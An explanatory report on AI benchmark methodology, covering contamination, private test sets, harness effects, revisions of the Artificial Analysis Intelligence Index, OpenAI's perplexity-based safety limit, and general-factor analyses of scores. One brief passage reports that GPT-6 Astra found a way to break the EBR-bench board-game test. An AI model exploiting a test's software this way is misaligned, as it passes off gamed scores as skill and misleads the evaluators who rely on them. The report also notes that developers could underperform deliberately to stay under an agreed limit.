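FrontierCode 2.0 requires a change that a maintainer would approve, which is a higher standard than passing the tests. According to IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report, a maintainer also considers whether the change touches only what it needs to, whether it fits the style of the existing code, and whether it risks breaking something later. A model that fixes a fault by rewriting half a file could pass on SWE-bench Verified and fail on FrontierCode 2.0.

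Maintainers helped to build the benchmark, but they don't read each new submission, so the score is a prediction of what they would accept. The prediction can be wrong because each of the 132 tasks needs its own written criteria, and good work gets zero if one "blocking" check is wrong. That may be a larger risk than a wrong test on SWE-bench Verified, because the criteria cover matters of taste. But a detailed rubric can also catch bad changes that would pass the tests.

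### Leaked questions and private tests

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen by accident, because companies train models on huge collections of web pages, which can include public benchmarks. SWE-bench is especially exposed because the original fixes are part of popular open-source programs, so a fix may appear many times in the training data even if the benchmark itself does not.

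Liang and colleagues (2025) tested for this kind of memory in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*. They gave models a description of a fault without the code and asked which file needed changing. Models named the right file up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench Verified and up to 53% of the time for repositories outside SWE-bench. The difference suggests memory, though not necessarily of the exact answer, since a programmer who has used Django for years could also guess the right file fairly often.

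Contamination doesn't always produce a perfect score. A model may have memorized a few answers, or it may have been trained on similar questions and learned the style of the test. Training on similar questions is harder to detect and define as contamination, because it also teaches real skills.

Searching during a test can have the same effect as contamination. Humanity's Last Exam removed questions that models could answer with a search tool but not without one, if they were easy to find on the web. Model scores were about the same afterward. FrontierCode forbids looking up solutions and enforces this rule with software that scans the record of each attempt.

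The usual protection against leaked questions is to keep some of the test private. HLE has both public and private questions, so a model that does much better on the public ones was probably trained on them. Artificial Analysis halved its Omniscience test to 3,000 questions this year, and the questions it removed included the 600 it had already published.

FrontierMath shows how hard it is to keep a test fully private. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to much of it. In March 2026, before the corrections, this access covered all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. Epoch AI held back the rest and compared OpenAI's models on the two parts:

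| Model and tier | Solved where OpenAI had the solutions | Solved where Epoch AI held them back |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

Epoch AI found no evidence in these results that the models had trained on the answers. On Tier 4, the models did better on the problems OpenAI had never seen, and neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's score differences is statistically significant. But the comparison could easily miss a moderate effect. Only 53 solutions in Tiers 1–3 were held back, so a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could be chance. The two sets of problems may also differ in difficulty. A better check would be whether OpenAI's models have a larger advantage than other companies' models on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has.

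Even a private test can leak during use, because testers usually send the questions to the company that hosts the model. Epoch AI ran DeepSeek-V3.2 through Fireworks, an outside host, for data security, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. Testers can do this with models whose weights are downloadable. Most leading models run only on computers that their developers control or rent, so testers have to rely on those developers not to train on the questions.

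Keeping questions private also slows the discovery of mistakes. Epoch AI has published only 12 of the FrontierMath problems, and it found the high error rate through its own review. Because HLE's questions are public, FutureHouse and others found faults in them within months.

The gap between open and closed models widened when the Intelligence Index moved toward private tests. IT之家 takes this as a sign that public questions had inflated some scores, but the tasks changed at the same time, so the wider gap doesn't prove that they had.

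### The software around the model

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a model has to discover by playing, depended heavily on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's own. Neither index includes ARC-AGI-3, though the ECI's September list includes its two predecessors. Version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index has no test of this kind.

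A harness can matter so much because long tasks depend on more than reasoning. As a game goes on, the record of earlier moves can grow too long for the model to use well. A good harness might save notes on the rules or summarize the earlier moves. If a model can find the rules but loses track of them, a better harness can raise its score a lot.

Differences between models are easier to interpret when all the models run in a standard harness, because the software is the same. A score from a developer's own harness is a better guide to what a customer with that software could achieve. The higher score is usually more relevant for judging danger, since someone who wants to misuse a model can also build a good harness. But a harness designed around one test may not help with other tasks.

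Even standard conditions suit some models better than others. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis uses a simple harness called mini-swe-agent, which always shows the model the full record of what it has done, without shortening or summarizing it. On Terminal-Bench-Science, the harness stops any command after 30 seconds unless the model runs it in the background. A model that doesn't adapt to this software limit will fail tasks that need long calculations.

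Limits on length can have similar effects. In November 2025, Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens on FrontierMath because they were increasingly reaching the old limit. It reran only some recent, high-performing models. Older models kept their scores from the lower limit, so part of the apparent progress between older and newer models could have come from the higher limit. The effect was probably small for models that rarely reached the old limit.

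A test's software also handles input and grading. On GDP.pdf, Artificial Analysis extracts the text itself and sends page images, while Surge AI sends the original file to each company's document service. The two also use different AI judges. The tasks are the same, but Artificial Analysis warns that the scores aren't directly comparable.

A model can also exploit a test's software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GPT-6 Astra had found "a creative way to break" EBR-bench, the board-game test in the ECI. Unless someone checks what the model did, a high score obtained this way would look like skill at the game.

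### Names, definitions and benchmark reviews

A test with a perfect answer key may still not measure what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025) calls this a problem of construct validity, a term from psychology for whether a test measures what it is meant to. For the paper, 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks were presented as measuring things like reasoning or safety that have no agreed definition. Only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

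One of their examples is a mathematics exam that students take without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. If a benchmark borrows those questions, a high score doesn't show that the model can solve the same problems with awkward numbers, although readers may take it as a measure of general mathematical reasoning.

The review covers benchmarks from research conferences. Several tests in the two indices are newer or come from companies, so the review's percentages may not apply to them, but the problem certainly does. The name "Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) suggests much more than a high score would show. The HLE paper says that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed-ended academic questions, but would not by itself suggest that a model can do research on its own.

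In October 2026, Epoch AI extended its auditing beyond its own tests by launching Benchmark Reviews, which sorts benchmarks into "verified", "flawed" and "not enough info". This gives people who use benchmarks one place to look for known problems. To correct a score, however, Epoch AI needs more than a label. It needs to know the error rate and whether the errors reject good answers or accept bad ones. Epoch AI also makes some of the benchmarks it might review, but its handling of FrontierMath suggests it is willing to publish embarrassing results.

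### The effect on an index

In a weighted average, the effect of a fault is easy to calculate. The table shows what three problems would do to a model's Intelligence Index score if each affected a single test with a weight of 10% or 15%:

| Problem | Change in the test score | Index points at 10% | Index points at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of answers in the key are wrong, for a model that solves 70% of sound questions | −10.5 points | −1.1 | −1.6 |
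| 20% of answers leak, for a model that would otherwise score 50% | +10 points | +1.0 | +1.5 |
| A different harness has as large an effect as on ARC-AGI-3 | +37.2 points | +3.7 | +5.6 |

Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by one point when version 5 came out, so any of these problems could have changed first place if it had affected only one of the two models. Wrong answers in the key are less likely to change rankings because they usually affect every model, while a leak or a better harness is more likely to help one company and not another. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 37%, a difference worth 3.1 index points. If 15% of the questions had wrong answers in the key and neither model got credit for them, removing those questions would increase the difference to about 3.6 points.

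In the ECI, errors that affect every model equally mostly make a benchmark look harder and have little effect on the models' capability estimates. But near the top of the score range, they can greatly shrink the estimated gap between models. Suppose two models solve 80% and 95% of the sound problems on FrontierMath Tier 4. With the test's estimated slope of 0.20, they should be about 8 ECI points apart. If 40% of the problems are impossible to get right, their raw scores are 48% and 57%, which would put them less than 2 points apart at the same slope.

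Epoch AI now corrects for this by rescaling scores on the old version, but the correction depends on the accuracy of the error estimate. With the original estimate of 7%, the two models would still have appeared only about 2 points apart. Other benchmarks would reduce the distortion in the published ECI, but by less for the strongest models, because only a few hard tests can still separate them.

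## What happens to rankings when an index is revised

When an index is revised, its tests change but the models stay the same, so if two models swap places, the revision is the reason. Artificial Analysis has published 13 versions of its Intelligence Index since February 2025, counting small patches, and one lasted a single day.

Version 4.1.1, released in August 2026, changed the graders but hardly changed the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that most models' scores moved by less than a point and that the largest change was 2.7 points. Later revisions moved scores by far more.

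### From exam questions to office work

The larger revisions since mid-2025 replaced most of the index:

| Version | Start | Tests added | Tests removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | AIME 2025, IFBench | AIME 2024, MATH-500 |
| 2.2 | August 2025 | AA-LCR | |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom | |
| 4.0 | January 2026 | GDPval-AA, AA-Omniscience, CritPt | MMLU-Pro, LiveCodeBench, AIME 2025 |
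| 4.1 | June 2026 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf | GPQA Diamond |
| 4.3 | September 2026 | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Banking |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam |

The three tests that Artificial Analysis dropped in January 2026 all resembled exams. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options, AIME is the high-school mathematics competition, and LiveCodeBench uses puzzles from programming contests. GDPval-AA, added at the same time, has models do practical tasks from 44 professions.

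Private tests' share of the weight rose with each revision starting in June, from about 20% to 40%, 45% and finally 60%. Artificial Analysis (2026) presented version 4.1 as a shift toward agentic tasks and gave 50% of the weight to tests with many steps and tools. That share fell to 40% in version 4.2 and rose to 60% in version 5.

Replacing saturated tests with hard ones lowers every score. When version 4.0 came out, the top score fell from 73 to 50, according to The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark*. By June, Claude Fable 5 had scored 64.9 on version 4.0, and it then scored 60 on version 4.1. A chart that joined the published totals across versions would wrongly show AI getting much worse in January 2026 and slightly worse in June.

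### GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of Artificial Analysis's index, five points behind Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis then published two revisions within about a week, according to TRT Haber, the news site of Turkey's public broadcaster. Fable 5.1 led by 57 to 55 on version 4.2, and the two models tied at 53 on version 4.3.

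Artificial Analysis published totals for several other models before and after these changes:

| Model | Before (version) | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 (4.1.1) | 53 | −13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 (4.1.1) | 51 | −12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 (4.1.1) | 53 | −8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 (4.1) | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 (4.1) | 47 | −12 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 (4.1) | 44 | −13 |

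GPT-6 Astra lost the fewest points. It also passed Claude Opus 5, which had been two points ahead of it.

Version 4.2 moved 34% of the index's weight. Scores generally fell, partly because some of that weight went to harder tests. The best models score about 94% on GPQA Diamond, which had a weight of 6%. On the new GDP.pdf test, GPT-6 Astra scored 33.2% and Fable 5.1 scored 26.2%. If both models scored 94% on GPQA Diamond, moving its 6% to GDP.pdf would by itself lower Astra's index score by about 3.6 points and Fable 5.1's by about 4.1.

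The gap between the two models shrank by three points, probably because older tests were given less weight. The weight of GDPval-AA fell from 20% to 10%, and Anthropic's models had been strong on that test. In June, Claude Fable 5 had an Elo rating of 1818 on it, compared with 1531 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The new tests don't explain the change, because GDP.pdf gave Astra an advantage of 0.7 points but Fable 5.1 was ahead on AA-Briefcase, which has a larger weight.

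Version 4.3 gives a cleaner comparison because it replaced tests worth only 15% of the index. Fable 5.1 lost four points and Astra lost two. If their scores on the other 85% stayed the same, Fable 5.1 scored about 27 percentage points lower on the new tests than on the ones they replaced, and Astra about 13 points lower. Either figure could be off by almost 7 points because Artificial Analysis rounds its totals. The test conditions also changed along with the tasks. Artificial Analysis said in the announcement that it had switched Terminal-Bench to a simpler harness and that the new version of the test had different time and computing limits.

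Artificial Analysis said it made the revisions because the leading models had saturated GPQA Diamond, the new tasks were closer to real work, and private tests would make the index harder to game. It had been preparing version 5 for months and brought parts of it forward because models were improving so quickly. On 4 September, it also said it had "deliberately held back updates" to keep the index stable during recent launches.

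The timing still looks awkward. Both revisions came within days of OpenAI's launch and helped its new model, and Artificial Analysis presumably knew how Astra did on the new tests before it published them. But the revisions don't seem to favor OpenAI's models in general. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, lost 12 points, while Claude Fable 5 lost 10. Two Claude models led the new test with the largest weight.

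Results at launch had also suggested that Astra's strengths lay outside the old index. Artificial Analysis reported "distinct stories" from its two main indices, as quoted in OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks*. Astra performed about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol on the Intelligence Index, but it equaled Claude Fable 5 on a separate index of coding agents, at lower cost. A revision that made the terminal tasks harder could therefore be expected to help Astra. The results may still have influenced the choice of date. Announcing revision dates in advance would be a simple way to remove that doubt.

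Astra and Fable 5.1 tied at 53, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63. TRT Haber reports that Fable 5.1 was better at knowledge work and scientific computing, and Astra at terminal work and automating business applications, although Fable 5.1 came out ahead on Epoch AI's separate software score.

### Version 5 and the open models

Version 5 had a larger effect on open models, those with downloadable weights. IT之家 reports that the best open model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3. On version 5, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46, 12 points behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Moonshot AI had not yet released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and the gap was 26 points counting only models that people could already download.

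The gap had been changing quickly before version 4.3, mostly because of new models. In June, the best open models were 16 points behind Claude Fable 5. In July, Kimi K3 scored 57 on the same version of the index, three points behind Fable 5, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Version 4.3 then doubled the gap between those two models to six points. In April, Stanford HAI had said that the gap between the top American and Chinese models was almost completely closed. It used other measures, but someone relying on the Intelligence Index could have agreed in July and disagreed in October.

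Comparing the same models across versions helps separate the effect of changed tests from the effect of new models. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on version 4.3 and 57 on version 5, while the open model GLM-5.3 fell from 44 to 32, so the gap between them grew from 9 points to 25. Small patches between the two versions changed some judges and the way Artificial Analysis fits Elo ratings, but they are unlikely to account for much of the 16-point increase.

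IT之家's view that training on public questions had inflated some scores doesn't fit the component scores very well. This is how the 12 points between Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro break down:

| Test | Tasks | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Public | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 points |
| HLE-Diamond | Public | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 points |
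| FrontierCode 2.0 | Private | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 points |
| The other six tests | Mostly private | 60% | | | About 2 points |

The three tests that were new in version 5 account for about 10 of the 12 points, and the two public ones account for nearly 7. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 54% to 58% of Claude's score on each of the three, so it did about equally badly on public and private tasks. It beat every other model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which is also public.

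HLE-Diamond is the most informative case because its questions come from an exam that has been public since 2025. If leaks had raised Kimi's scores much more than Claude's, one would expect a small gap here, but the gap was 31 percentage points. The original exam had the same 10% weight in version 4.3 and probably also separated the two models, so HLE-Diamond contributes 3.1 points to the overall 12-point gap but may not have contributed to its growth from 3 points.

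Leaks could still have played a role. Terminal-Bench-Science is public but new, so companies had little time to train on it. A model that had memorized the old tests would lose that advantage on any new test, public or private. Artificial Analysis removed the old tests that could have leaked.

Test difficulty can also change the gap between two models, even without leaks. Suppose two models differ by a fixed amount in ability and their scores follow the S-shaped curve of item response theory. If they score 95% and 87% on an easy test, then on a harder test where the better model scores 60%, the other scores about 35%. The gap grows from 8 points to 25 although neither model has changed. However, version 5 wasn't harder for every model, because GPT-6 Astra's total went up.

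Comparing the same model at different thinking settings suggests that the new tests spread scores out more. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores higher when it is set to think for longer, and the gap between its lowest and highest settings grew from 20 points on version 4.3 to 29 on version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the gap grew from 10 points to 20. A model has the same training data at every setting, so the wider gaps can't be the result of having seen different questions. However, leaked questions could still have affected the comparison by raising low-effort scores on the old tests, because a model needs little thought to repeat a memorized answer.

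The subject mix also changed. Version 5 removed GDPval-AA, which tests practical tasks, and a test of questions about long documents. It added a test of scientific work at the command line, on which most open models score below 10%. An open model may simply be weaker at that work.

Version 5 changed all of these things at once, so the totals don't show the effect of each one. A better experiment would hold the subject and difficulty fixed. Zapier, for example, has a public and a private set of AutomationBench tasks. If the two sets are equally hard, running Kimi and Claude on both would show whether Kimi's score drops more than Claude's on the private tasks.

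### A scale that stays the same

Revisions also leave many older models without a current score, because retesting them is expensive. On 2 November, Raschka had 110 models in his online gallery, 87 of which had pages at Artificial Analysis. Only 15 had a version 5 total. Globaia, which runs a dashboard on AI risks, switched from the Intelligence Index to the ECI that month because only the newest models had version 5 scores, so the index could no longer show progress since 2023.

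Artificial Analysis released its own solution, the Progress Index, with version 5. The new index covers the main language models since November 2022 and uses item response theory to put them on one scale, much as Epoch AI does. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* now uses the Progress Index for its charts of progress over time, including those that compare countries and open models with closed ones, but still uses the Intelligence Index to rank the current leaders. The company also uses the Progress Index to track how the price of a given level of capability has changed.

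This solves the problem of falling totals because the fit allows for harder tests, so the January 2026 revision would not have made the best model look 23 points worse. It also has an advantage over the ECI, since the data come from Artificial Analysis' own tests, while Epoch AI has to combine results from many testers. The disadvantage is that one company's choice of tests determines the whole scale.

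Even on a common scale, rankings depend on which tests are included. The tests that helped GPT-6 Astra in September would also raise it relative to Fable 5.1 on the Progress Index. Old models' scores can also change, because every new test adds evidence about them. Globaia notes that earlier ECI scores can shift by a few points when Epoch AI refits the index, and Progress Index scores should shift too unless Artificial Analysis freezes the old estimates.

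Comparisons across many years are also less certain than recent ones. Chatbots from 2022 and agents from 2026 share hardly any useful tests, so they have to be linked through models from the years between. If each of four links had an independent error of 2 points, the error across the chain would be 4 points.

### Comparing models by perplexity

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that doesn't need new tests. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that developers should compare how well their base models predict text. A base model is the product of the first and largest stage of training, before a company turns it into an assistant. Pachocki points out that it would make little sense to run GPT-2 on today's benchmarks, and that GPT-4 had largely saturated those of GPT-2's time, but the same prediction task works for both models.

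A base model reads a text and gives a probability for each possible next token. The score depends on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −average of log(probability of the actual next token)

If a model gave the right tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 50%, its log-perplexity would be 0.92, using natural logarithms. Raising *e* to that power gives the perplexity, where lower is better. Here it is 2.5, which means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

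OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed collection of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. These values mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the right token a 37% chance, while the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. Pachocki expects further new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, though he doesn't know what they will be.

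He wants to use the measure to set limits as well as to make comparisons. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, developers would agree not to go beyond a certain level until they could monitor their models well enough, for example with a successor to today's methods of reading a model's reasoning. He did not name a first limit or a date.

Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for such limits. Microsoft soon published a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 base model, about the same as for the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. The two figures are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, and OpenAI let Microsoft use the same test data.

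Comparing models by log-perplexity can be misleading if they use different tokenizers. Suppose two models are equally good at predicting a 400-byte file, with a total loss of 80, but one tokenizer splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00, a difference as large as the progress from GPT-3.5 to the 0.8 level. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested dividing by bytes instead, which gives both models the same score. Scores would still depend on the choice of text, because a company that trains its model on more code will do better on a test made of code.

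The most serious objection is that the measure leaves out everything a company does after the first stage of training. Pachocki lists this limitation himself, along with the difficulty of comparing companies, in remarks quoted in Mint's *Explained*. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without lowering its perplexity. The newsletter thezvi notes that OpenAI's chart shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 came out almost three years later and led the Intelligence Index in January 2026. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period.

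Equal steps on the chart could also represent very different amounts of progress. Some of the text is unpredictable, so no model's error can reach zero, and nobody knows how low it can go. If the minimum were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artifact of how the company measured it, which thezvi doubts but doesn't rule out, since OpenAI admits that it has little held-out data.

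Researchers at Google DeepMind have said that a low perplexity score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If companies agreed on a limit, they would also have a reason to make their models look worse than they are. A developer close to the limit could leave some of the code that resembles the test data out of training, which would raise the model's perplexity on the test while hardly affecting what it can do.

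## Whether benchmark scores reflect one ability or several

A single total makes most sense if models that do well on one test also do well on the others, and for the most part they do. Epoch AI's *benchmark correlations* compares the rankings that about 15 benchmarks give the models they have in common. Two benchmarks typically have a correlation of 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. Tests from different fields, such as mathematics and coding, correlate almost as strongly (0.68) as tests from the same field (0.79).

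Researchers often summarize this agreement as a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the variation in scores across many tests. The psychologist Charles Spearman proposed one for people in 1904, because those who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in people's scores. The figure is usually higher for AI models, but their scores can rise together for reasons other than a single ability.

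### Finding the first component

The simplest method is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, called the first component. The second component captures as much as possible of what is left. Take four invented models and two tests:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Average | Maths minus coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
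| A | 80 | 60 | 70 | +20 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 | −20 |
| C | 40 | 20 | 30 | +20 |
| D | 20 | 40 | 30 | −20 |

The correlation between the two tests is 0.6, and the first component is the average of the two scores. Every score is the model's average plus or minus 10. The averages lie 20 points above or below the overall mean of 50, so their variance is 20², or 400. The scores' deviations from those averages have a variance of 10², or 100. The first component therefore explains 400 of the total variance of 500, or 80%.

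Models A and B have the same average score, although A is 20 points better at maths and 20 points worse at coding. If someone tested only these two models, the average would explain none of the variation in their scores. A general factor that looks strong across models of widely varying overall ability can therefore disappear when the range is narrow.

The share of variance that the first component explains also depends on the number of tests. If *k* tests all have the same correlation *r* with each other, the share is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / *k*. That is 50% for two uncorrelated tests and 76% for ten tests with a correlation of 0.73.

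Researchers therefore compare a component with those found in tables of random numbers, a method called parallel analysis. *AGC-Bench* (2026) did this for 83 models in six areas of creativity. Each area adds 1 to the total variance, and the first component accounted for 4.89 of the 6, or 81.5%. In 95% of 1,000 random tables, the first component's variance was no larger than 1.53.

Factor analysis separates the variation that a test shares with other tests from the variation specific to that test, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) explains. Researchers can also specify several possible structures in advance and see which one fits the data best. In a bifactor model, each answer depends on a general ability and on a second ability that matters only for that benchmark:

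P(correct answer) = σ(*a* × general ability + *b* × benchmark ability − difficulty)

If *b* is zero, this is the same kind of one-dimensional curve that the ECI uses. Multidimensional item response models allow any number of abilities, and each test has its own weight for each ability. The curve usually depends on the weighted sum of the abilities, so an AI model can make up for a weakness in one with a strength in another.

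These methods come from exams with many test-takers and relatively few questions, whereas AI data can have more questions than models. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) analyzes the answers of 4,272 models to 13,232 questions from MMLU. It warns that the usual estimation methods may not suit so many questions, and that models' abilities may form clusters instead of the bell curve those methods often assume.

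### Results from 2023 to 2026

Early studies found different numbers of abilities. Burnell and colleagues (2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Ilić and Gignac then found a strong general factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks. They suggest that it may reflect achievement, meaning what a model has learned, instead of intelligence (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023). Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) summarized many benchmarks with a few components and related these to the computing power used in training.

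Later studies mostly found one large factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) used Artificial Analysis' results for 156 models, and parallel analysis supported only one factor. The main results are:

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
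| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | 6 areas of creativity | 81.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The studies used different methods, tests and ranges of models, so their percentages don't rank how general the models are. The 75% is close to the 76% that the formula gives for ten tests with Epoch AI's median correlation, so those two results may reflect much the same pattern.

Krakauer's five tests were MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval (a coding test) and GPQA Diamond. The first component explained 90% of the variance and gave all five tests nearly equal weight. On a set of four tests, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models had begun to split the general factor, but the later group contained only four models. Four models can produce at most three components,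 so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores were random.

After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative and the average correlation was −0.24. Krakauer reads this as evidence of specialization beneath the general factor, but the average is weak evidence. Removing a component that weights five tests almost equally makes each model's remaining scores add up to about zero, so the correlations must average roughly −0.25 whatever the models are like. The correlations that stayed positive are more informative. MATH and GPQA Diamond still had a correlation of 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval had one of 0.53, so there may be two smaller groups of related skills.

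### Claudiness and scores by subject

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the first component of the data behind the ECI captures only about half of the variance. The analysis left out benchmarks from before 2023, which probably narrowed the range of difficulty and so lowered the first component's share. Many scores were also missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar models, which may have made the data look more one-dimensional than they are.

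The second component was only borderline significant. It had positive weights for tests of office work and computer use, and negative weights for a video test, a visual puzzle test and FrontierMath Tier 4. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness", as the five models that scored highest on it were all Claude models. The five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

To produce separate mathematics and software scores, Epoch AI keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general fit and re-estimates each model's capability using only the tests in that subject. A mathematics score of 170 therefore means that a model does as well on mathematics tests as expected of a model with an overall ECI of 170. Because the scores compare AI models with one another, a model with a higher mathematics score than software score isn't necessarily better at mathematics than at programming in any absolute sense.

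In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had an overall ECI of 166, and its scores were reportedly 170 for mathematics and 164 for software. On the curve estimated earlier for FrontierMath Tier 4, a model at 166 should score about 71% and a model at 170 about 84%, so the overall score would understate Astra's results on such a test by about 13 percentage points. Someone who used the overall score to choose a programming assistant would expect too much from Astra, which scored below Claude Fable 5.1 on software despite having a higher overall ECI.

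Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found that most generations of Claude did better on software than expected from their overall ECI. Claude's weakness in mathematics may be shrinking, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within 1 point of their overall scores.

### Four abilities, with people on the same scale

In 2026, outside researchers rebuilt the ECI with four abilities per model instead of one and added nine human groups as test-takers, from average people to committees of experts. A single number can't sensibly rank people and AI models together, because most people find the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI easy and graduate science questions very hard, while many models show the opposite pattern. On GPQA Diamond, which consists of such science questions, skilled generalists scored 22%, slightly worse than guessing.

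The researchers named each ability after looking at the tests that depend on it most:

| Ability | Typical tests | Leading models compared with people, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI and other visual puzzles | Probably above average people, below experts |
| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, chemistry and biology questions | Above every human group |
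| Agentic capabilities | Remote Labor Index, SWE-bench Pro | About level with skilled generalists |
| Older question answering | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | Unknown, because nobody has run the leading models on the most typical tests |

The second row is less impressive than it seems, because doing well on those tests takes a very broad memory, and nearly everyone with a doctorate knows only their own field well. Even specialists scored only 43% on the chemistry questions, while the best model scored 81%.

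The data were barely sufficient to identify four abilities. Only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and benchmark had a score. When the researchers fitted the model without extra assumptions, different runs found different sets of abilities. They then assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at everything, and that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. With these assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four of them still placed the human groups differently.

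The four-ability version predicted left-out scores much better than a version with one ability. Some of that advantage probably comes from including people, because the one-ability version had to rank people and models in the same order on every test. The result is good evidence that people and AI models have different profiles, but weaker evidence that describing AI models alone takes four numbers.

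### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce similar scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer that improves it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things. Epoch AI treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding with tools didn't make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

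It is also reasonable to think that benchmark scores reflect one ability, because language models all learn mainly by predicting text. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that this shared training may matter more for their scores than anything developers do later. But models also learn from much of the same text, which could make their scores rise together even if the skills being tested have little in common.

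Newer models tend to be better at everything, so scores on different tests will correlate strongly when the models were released over several years. Krakauer estimated the trend over time for each of the five tests and subtracted it. The first component then explained 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so release dates account for some of its strength but far from all of it. The correction is crude because it removes real improvements in a shared ability if they happened steadily over time, and it leaves in the difference between a large and a small model released on the same day.

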